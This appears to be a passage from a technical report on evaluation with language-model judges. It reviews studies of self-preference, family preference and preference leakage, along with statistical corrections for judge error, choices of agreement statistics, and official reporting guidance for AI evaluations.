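To find out whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved, researchers need an outside standard. Answer keys and unit tests provide one for mathematics and code. For open-ended tasks, researchers use human labels, which are noisy, or third-party model judges, which may have biases of their own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Undeserved self-preference remained, especially on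 questions that the judge had answered badly.

### Recognising one's own writing

An influential early explanation was that models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment and three others with a control. Earlier studies had measured how often a judge chose its own answer when it was the worse of the two. But a judge that can't tell which answer is better and guesses will do this half the time. As a control, the new study replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competing one. It counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own answer than the replacement.

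On average, only 10.4% of the originally measured effect remained. In the repeat of the 2024 experiment, the effect changed sign. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary in 47 to 49% of cases, but chose another model's inferior summary 18 to 23 percentage points more often. A weakness of this result is that GPT-5, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior.

The results also vary widely around the average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 62% of cases, 19 points more often than another model's wrong answer. If some of the control answers came from the judge's own family, the subtraction would also have removed any family preference.

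### Do yes-or-no criteria remove the effect?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favour their own answers when each criterion has an objectively correct verdict. Twelve models judged one another's answers on IFEval, where a program can check the instructions, such as "no commas". They also judged programs from LiveCodeBench, with one criterion for each of 5,685 unit tests.

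The researchers measured the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly marked as passed. They then divided the share for the judge's own answers by the share for answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
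| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. The effect was much stronger on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. But GPT-5 judged 97% of the unit tests correctly, so its ratio probably comes from dividing one small error rate by another.

A judge may also overlook a mistake in its own answer because it still has the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. For example, a model might misread a task, write a faulty program, and misread the task again when judging that program. Pombal and colleagues controlled for how hard each program was for the twelve judges on average, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. That control doesn't account for blind spots specific to one model. The judge's own score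 comes out too high whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated misunderstanding.

On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points out of 100 higher than its usual strictness would predict. The reference labels came from a majority vote of five other models, not from humans. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Objective criteria therefore reduce self-preference in some tasks but don't eliminate it. On IFEval, self-preference was still clearly worse when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria.

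### Are more capable models fairer?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, marked every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average marks differed by at most 0.25.

Each model then judged such pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer in 43.4% of pairs, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme with −22.9 points, meaning it chose its own answers unusually rarely. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

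More capable models were not fairer. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer in at least 80% of clearly unequal pairs, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either.

The figures for individual models are less certain. Yang and colleagues compared a judge's choices about its own answers with its choices about other answers, but not with other judges' choices on the same pairs. If most judges prefer LongCat's answers for a quality that the two marking models' marks didn't capture, LongCat would look biased for agreeing with those judges. This could easily happen because the two models' marks correlated at only 0.66. The measure also can't detect self-preference in a judge that chooses by position. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, looks neutral, but it chose its own answer in both orders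 in only 0.7% of pairs.

### Family preference

The same difficulty arises with model families, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can distort the result. Four families of older open models judged answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win. The simple measure of favouritism is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three.

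| Family | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other judges | Difference | Simple measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

Qwen and Yi had the same bias when judges were compared on the same family's answers. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. The simple measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

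Model judges may favour answers from their own family partly because those answers are more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues found that, to the judge, the tokens of same-family answers were on average about twice as probable as those of other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because whatever makes a text predictable to the judge may also lead the judge to rate it highly.

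The results from Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges favour a related model's answer nearly as much as their own. Judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes the judge's own answer. If all judges count equally, combining it with the 1.22-position self-preference implies a lift of about 1.4 positions for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for the related model's.

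Other studies found weaker or mixed effects:

- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no family preference in any of three families.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small positive shifts for Gemma and Llama, of 3.8 and 2.6 points, and a negative one of 2.8 points for Qwen.
- In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two of the six marked their family down.

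An organisation therefore can't assume a standard correction for family preference. It has to measure the effect for its own judge and task.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different family that was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained "student" models on 30,000 answers from one of three "teachers": GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The students started as versions of Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B that had no instruction training. Each teacher then judged its own student's answers against those of another teacher's student.

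The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both judges. If that average is 50%, a score of 24% means the student wins 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
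| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. Leakage may depend on how much the two teachers differ in style. Most of the follow-up tests used only Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pairing with strong leakage, so those tests probably show more leakage than is typical.

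In those tests, leakage was lower when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when a closely related model replaced the teacher as judge, and to 2.8% with a model from an older series. When the training used the teacher to choose between answers instead of writing them, the score was 5.2%. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, but there was no safe threshold.

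The judges favoured their students' answers even though they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from in 82.4% of cases, so the teachers had left traces in the text. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which are related to GPT-4 through their training data, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on Arena. Three models are too few to separate the effect of leakage from the effects of the many other differences between the two leaderboards.

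### What judges do when told who wrote an answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated authorship from writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. They then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7.

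Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied considerably, with some favouring their own selections and others disfavouring them.

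The researchers then labelled selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label, and six of them both raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

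Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The label "your own" states the relation directly, while a judge shown a model name has to match that name to itself. The medical answers also gave the judges much more text to assess than a list of story ingredients did.

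The two studies also reached different results on blind judging. Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference when they removed the writing, while Ansari and colleagues found a strong effect when they kept it. These results fit the idea that judges respond to familiar style and standards, but the tasks differ in too many ways to confirm it.

### How well the remedies work

Hiding authorship does little about preferences that come from the text, since the judges in the medical study were already blind.

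Using a judge from another family removes self-preference and the direct family link. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes the families of both the tested student and its teacher from its panel of three judges. It also hides authorship and checks whether each finding holds under each judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging only, but warns that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping data. An unrelated judge can also have other weaknesses. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model audit the judge's verdicts and found that an auditor from the same family corrected little, while which auditor from another family worked best depended on the bias.

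Using several judges dilutes any one judge's self-preference, but the errors they share remain. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Dilution may not be enough when systems are closely ranked. In the medical ranking by all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. If each model's vote on its own answer is left out, Sonnet moves ahead, with 4.47 against 4.67. A panel should therefore exclude models' votes on their own answers, and preferably on answers from other models in their family.

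Changing the judge's prompt reduces self-preference less reliably. Yang and colleagues asked four biased judges to choose a winner on each of five criteria and took the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, which implies an average fall of only about 10 to 19% for the other three, depending on how the overall average was calculated. Ansari and colleagues found that removing the rubric made almost no difference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results from the same method.

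Li and colleagues tested remedies for preference leakage on answer pairs with human labels. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer than the competing one. The gap was 17.8 points, and neither warning the judge nor paraphrasing the answers reduced it. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of labelled items reduced it to 7.3 points.

### What to disclose and what outsiders can't check

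| Relation | What the report should state | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | Exact versions of the judge and every tested system | Whether they match |
| Same family | Developer and base model of each, and any judge that shares a family with a tested system | Only what developers publish about the base models |
| Training data | Whether the judge or a relative wrote, chose or scored training data for a tested system | Rarely anything, since most developers keep training data secret |
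| Development | Whether developers used the same judge to improve or select a tested system | Usually nothing, unless the developer says so |
| Authorship | Whether the judge saw names or labels, and their wording | The printed prompt and the judged answers |

A judge's brand name is not enough to identify its model family. Perplexity Decider and Clef both have a Qwen base, so using either to judge a Qwen system could introduce family preference that readers could miss if they saw only the brand name.

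If the judge is related to a tested system, the report should also give results from an unrelated judge and say whether the winner changes. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how outcomes change with the panel's make-up. In their data, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two competitors gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Part of that difference is ordinary disagreement between judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, names its three judges and estimates how much more lenient they are towards their own families, after accounting for each judge's strictness and each system's quality.

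Even a careful organisation can't rule out links between judge and system that it doesn't know about. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses different judges for training and evaluation, but notes that "leakage-free" describes its experiment and not the data the models were first trained on. A developer may not know how much AI-written text its web data contains, or which models wrote it. A classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained might show that a system resembles a possible teacher, but it can't prove that one learned from the other. If the organisation has no information about training data, the report should call the relation "unknown" rather than say there is none.

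## How should the judge's errors enter the reported result?

A judge's raw score reflects both the quality of the answers and the judge's own mistakes. Judging more answers makes the score look more certain but doesn't remove the effect of those mistakes. An organisation can estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set and use them to correct the score. The corrected score has a wider margin of error, and it can be less accurate than the raw score if the error rates are wrong.

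### Sensitivity and specificity

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the correction uses the judge's sensitivity (q1, the share of good answers it accepts) and specificity (q0, the share of bad answers it rejects). Human labellers decide which answers are good, so both numbers depend on who the labellers are. The judge Narayanan tested tracked experts but not crowdworkers, so its error rates would depend on which group supplied the labels.

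Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge accepts a share q1 of the good answers and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones. Its raw score p is therefore, on average:

E[p] = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

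Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (q0 = 0.7). If 600 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge accepts 540 of the good answers and 120 of the 400 bad ones, so the raw score is 0.66. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.60, which is the true score.

| True score | Average raw score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 |
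| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 |

This judge overrates systems with a true score below 0.75 and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between systems, so true scores of 0.60 and 0.70 appear only 0.06 apart.

### The same correction for a win rate

In a pairwise test, θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer system A. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and specificity is how often it picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent.

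If both rates are 0.8, a true win rate of 60% for A appears as 56%. The lead shrinks, but A still wins. Unequal rates are more dangerous because they can reverse the result. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the judge favours A, and a true win rate of 45% appears as 57%. Self-preference or a bias towards A's formatting would produce this pattern.

The formula does not handle ties. An organisation can drop them, but its result then covers only decisive comparisons. Lee and colleagues also describe a version for more than two verdicts, which uses a table of how often the judge returns each verdict for each human verdict. With A, B and tie, the table has six independent rates instead of two, so estimating them requires more human labels.

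### How wide the margin becomes

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty belongs in the result. For n test items, m1 calibration items that people accepted and m0 that they rejected, Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. In the example, with 1,000 test items, the raw score's usual margin is 0.03, so its interval runs from 0.63 to 0.69 and excludes the true score of 0.60. With 100 calibration items per label, the corrected score is 0.60 with a margin of 0.10.

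About three-quarters of the corrected score's variance comes from the calibration set. Running the judge on an unlimited number of answers would therefore reduce the margin only to 0.08, while using 400 calibration items per label would reduce it to 0.06.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, but a judge that misreads an answer may get several rubric criteria wrong at once. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the result for each. The organisation should draw whole answers rather than single verdicts. If two systems answered the same questions, it should draw each question with both answers. Recalculating the ranking in every sample also shows how often the order changes.

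### When the correction fails

The first problem is that the correction magnifies errors when the judge is weak. Its denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is known as Youden's J, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1.7 when J is 0.6 and by 5 when J is 0.2. The correction can also give an impossible result, such as −0.08 for a raw score of 0.25 with the error rates from the example. The code from Lee and colleagues replaces negative values with 0, which a report should mention.

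A correction can also do harm when it relies on too few human labels. Lee and colleagues tested it on Arena votes for six older systems, using a random 10% of the votes for calibration in each of 100 trials. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates reproduced it in 86% of trials and the corrected ones in 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the share of trials with the correct ranking from 61% to 75%.

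An organisation with few labels should also consider ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. In the running example, 200 human labels on a random sample of test answers give a margin of 0.07, smaller than the corrected judge's 0.10. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval.

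The way an organisation selects the calibration items also affects the corrected score. In the example, the judge accepts 660 answers and rejects 340. If people label 100 of each, the sample contains too many rejected answers, so sensitivity appears to be 0.82 instead of 0.90, and specificity 0.82 instead of 0.70. The "corrected" score is then 0.75, which is further from the truth than the raw score. The organisation can avoid this by drawing the sample at random, or by weighting each labelled item by the number of test items it represents.

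### One calibration set for several systems

An organisation can measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every system only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on each system's answers. If it does, reusing the rates saves money on human labels, and errors in the estimated rates partly cancel out when the organisation compares two systems.

Suppose systems A and B both have a true score of 0.60, but B's wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so the raw scores are 0.66 and 0.70. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.60 and 0.67, which widens B's false lead from four points to nearly seven.

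Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key, so the true scores were known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses prediction-powered inference, explained below.

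| Method | Maths, true lead +0.3 | Biology, true lead +4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was better in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction made that error much larger. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Even the best method overestimated Gemma's lead.

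Fiedler proposes checking J for each system and the difference in J between systems. In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, so both checks clearly failed. In maths, J was 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a false lead. The checks can therefore give good reason to reject shared error rates, but they can't prove that shared rates are safe. They also need human labels for every system, which removes much of the saving.

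### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Fiedler tested a later version, PPI++:

estimate = human score on the calibration set + λ × (judge's score on the test set − judge's score on the calibration set)

Suppose people accept 58% of a calibration sample of 200 randomly drawn answers. The judge accepts 64% of the same answers and 66% of the full test set. The sample therefore seems slightly worse than the test set, so the formula adjusts the human score upwards. With a weight λ of 0.64, the estimate is 0.58 + 0.64 × (0.66 − 0.64), or about 0.59.

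PPI++ sets λ, the weight on the judge's labels, to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is weak, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so its variance grows sharply when a weak judge brings J close to zero.

The next table extends the running example to two systems with true scores of 0.60 and 0.70. The judge marks 1,000 answers from each system and has the same error rates on both. People label 200 random answers per system, or 200 in total where the systems share error rates. The margins are in percentage points and come from the standard variance formulas.

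| Method | Human labels | Margin for the first system | Margin for the 10-point difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | 400 | 7 | 9 |
| Correction, shared error rates | 200 | 10 | 7 |
| Correction, separate error rates | 400 | 10 | 14 |
| PPI++ | 400 | 6 | 8 |

Assuming shared error rates gives the smallest margin for the comparison and needs half the labels, but that margin doesn't account for the risk that the error rates differ. PPI++ gives a margin almost as small without that assumption.

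The Rogan–Gladen correction has a different advantage in that it stays accurate when the share of good answers differs between the calibration and test sets. Lee and colleagues show this with a simulation that varies the share in the calibration set while holding the judge at q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and the true test score at 0.50. The original form of prediction-powered inference, with λ = 1, does not stay accurate under these conditions. If 75% of the calibration answers are good, its formula gives 0.60 instead of 0.50.

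Each method therefore depends on a different assumption. Prediction-powered inference needs calibration answers that represent the test answers of the same system. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use an older or deliberately balanced calibration set, and a leaderboard can apply it to new systems without new labels, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. This assumption is strong because length, tone and formatting affect many judges and differ between systems. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

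For a comparison of a few systems, PPI++ with fresh labels for each system is the better default. The Rogan–Gladen correction makes more sense when new labels are impractical and earlier checks found stable error rates. Sharing labels across systems in PPI++ is not a third option, because Fiedler shows that it would need λ = 1/J to be unbiased, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

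### Ties, missing verdicts and scales

Many reports give an agreement figure instead of error rates. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that the papers handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs in different ways and almost never explained their choice.

The choice can change every figure. In one of their worked examples, a person and a judge each mark 100 criteria as "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". The last two columns are calculated from the same counts.

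| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items used | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the item | 70 | 71% | 0.42 | 75% | 67% |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 | 67% | 73% |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 60% | 0.37 | | |

The judge's verdicts are the same in both rows, but it looks better at recognising met criteria in the first and unmet criteria in the second. Ties in a pairwise test raise the same problem.

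Dropping items also changes what the test covers, because missing verdicts are rarely random. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a program couldn't read the judge's output for 30 of 210 answers. All 30 belonged to three of the 15 questions, and two of those lost all their answers, so the remaining results cover only 13 questions.

Coarser scales usually raise raw agreement. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, a judge using a three-level scale matched an expert on 81.3% of 150 verdicts. Merging the lower two levels raised agreement to 89.3% and kappa from 0.72 to 0.77. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, agreement between model judges could be reported as 59% if it means giving the same mark on a five-point scale, or 92% if it means giving marks within one point of each other.

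### Choosing an agreement statistic

For yes-or-no verdicts, a long list of statistics may contain little information. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that several common statistics always have the same value on such data: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient. Reporting more than one of them looks like extra evidence but adds none. Their survey lists no clear case of this mistake, because the papers with several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the statistics do differ.

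Kappa adds some information. It equals the shared value if the judge and people accept the same share of answers, and is otherwise closer to zero. But kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In this invented example, people accept 50 of 100 answers:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers accepted | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Bad answers accepted | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
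| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raw score for the system | 30% | 70% |

The two judges have the same agreement and kappa, but their raw scores are 40 points apart. Publishing the four counts behind the agreement figure solves this problem.

For rubrics, the report must also state how it combined agreement across criteria. If a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a criterion that most answers meet and 0.2 on a rare one, the average is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives nearly 0.9 and hides the low agreement on the rare criterion.

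### What a high agreement figure can hide

Some statistics that seem to measure the judge mostly describe the test. Zhu studied KR-20, a reliability coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. It is attractive because it needs no human labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers that Zhu had constructed so the correct verdicts were certain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations with a fixed error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

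The error rates were far more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained, so q0 was 0.896 and q1 was 0.999. Answers averaged 5.45 correct points out of ten, so the formula for E[p] predicts that Haiku would award 0.47 points too many. Zhu measured an excess of 0.46. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, which shows where to improve the rubric.

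An average over all answers can also hide a weakness on the ones that matter. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, checked GPT-5.4-mini against three blind reviewers on each of 45 exam solutions. Several statistics describe the same comparison:

- The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average.
- On whether a solution passed, kappa was 0.60.
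- The judge's average mark was almost identical to the reviewers', with a difference of 0.01 points out of 100.
- On a typical solution, however, the judge was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average.

The last figure matters most for an individual pass mark, and the third matters most for a system's average score. But the third covers human and AI solutions together, so errors in opposite directions may cancel out.

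Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. They compared it with each of the five reviewers, allowing it a small margin because it is cheaper. To pass, it had to do at least as well as half of them. When the reference was the mark given by the expert who had set the task, the judge did at least as well, within that margin, as 60% of the reviewers on human-written solutions and none of them on AI-written ones. It therefore failed on the AI-written solutions, which matter most because the benchmark's main purpose is to rank AI systems.

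The failure is uncertain because only 15 of the 45 solutions came from AI systems, and small samples make this test harder to pass. The 60% is also uncertain, with an interval from 15% to 95%. Nagl and colleagues rightly call the positive result promising but not established.

Error rates from a public benchmark may not apply to another task either. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa, and Llama 3.3 70B placed fifth on MT-Bench, which measures preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple predictor using only surface features of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge can therefore reach moderate agreement without assessing the content, and its error rates may change when it evaluates systems with a different style.

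### The quantities a report needs

| Quantity | What to give |
| --- | --- |
| Target | What the score estimates, and whose labels count as the truth |
| Raw result | The judge's score or win rate and the number of test items |
| Judge's errors | The counts behind sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals for both rates and for J |
| Calibration set | Its size for each label, how the organisation drew it, and which systems wrote the answers |
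| Missing verdicts | The number of ties, refusals and unreadable outputs, and how the calculation treats them |
| Agreement | The verdict scale, raw agreement and one suitable statistic, with the method for combining criteria |
| Corrected result | The method, the estimate and a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set |
| Comparison | The corrected difference with its own interval, whether the systems share error rates, and the difference in J |

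In the running example, the result would read: "The judge accepted 66% of 1,000 answers. On 200 answers that people had labelled (100 good and 100 bad), its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 70%. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 70%." If the judge is too weak or the calibration set too small for a useful correction, the organisation should publish the raw score as a measure of the judge's verdicts and make no claim about the true score.

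## What do reporting standards ask for, and what do evaluations disclose?

Under official guidance, most of it voluntary, evaluators should name the judge, describe how it scores answers and check its verdicts against people's. Public records of AI evaluations suggest that most reports omit even basic settings of the systems tested. There is less evidence about judges, but it also suggests that most reports omit basic details.

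### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The comment period closed on 31 March. NIST's news list, which runs to late November, includes no announcement of a final version.

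The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which produced the draft, had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October, when it co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its newest evaluation draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

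The last part of AI 800-2 covers reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing the result for each item alongside the totals. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for each item are especially useful when a judge decides the outcome, because readers can apply a different tie rule or look for questions that the judge scored wrongly.

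The Princeton researchers give an example of what totals can hide. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, grading errors penalised agents for tasks they had solved, which made confident agents look overconfident. On a subset without the known errors, confidence matched results better for nearly all the agents. They want the final guidance to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety, and to recommend reporting how much results vary between repeated runs of each task.

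The July 2026 *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific about judges, though its advice covers keeping records rather than publishing them. It advises outside evaluators to keep one set of logs of the tested system doing the tasks and another of the judge assessing the answers. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and the scoring settings.

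*Best Practice* also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and other parts of the test on separate data. Its rule of thumb is to look closely at two to five items first, use 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and keep 20 to 30% for the reported result. This split can leave too few items for a close comparison. With 1,000 items, it leaves about 250 for the result, which raises the margin of error on a win rate near 50% from three points to six. A footnote in *Best Practice* says that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so an organisation with a large test can tune on a much smaller share of it.

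*Best Practice* does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. Many safety comparisons that rely on a model judge therefore fall outside its scope.

A post by the Canadian member of the same network, whose short name is the AAIMES Network, deals with publication directly. It asks evaluators to make clear:

- the judge model's version and prompt, or the rubric that human raters received
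- the calculation behind the score, and the reason for choosing this method
- how far people audited the automatic scores
- confidence intervals, for almost every evaluation
- the evaluator's relationship with the developer of the tested system.

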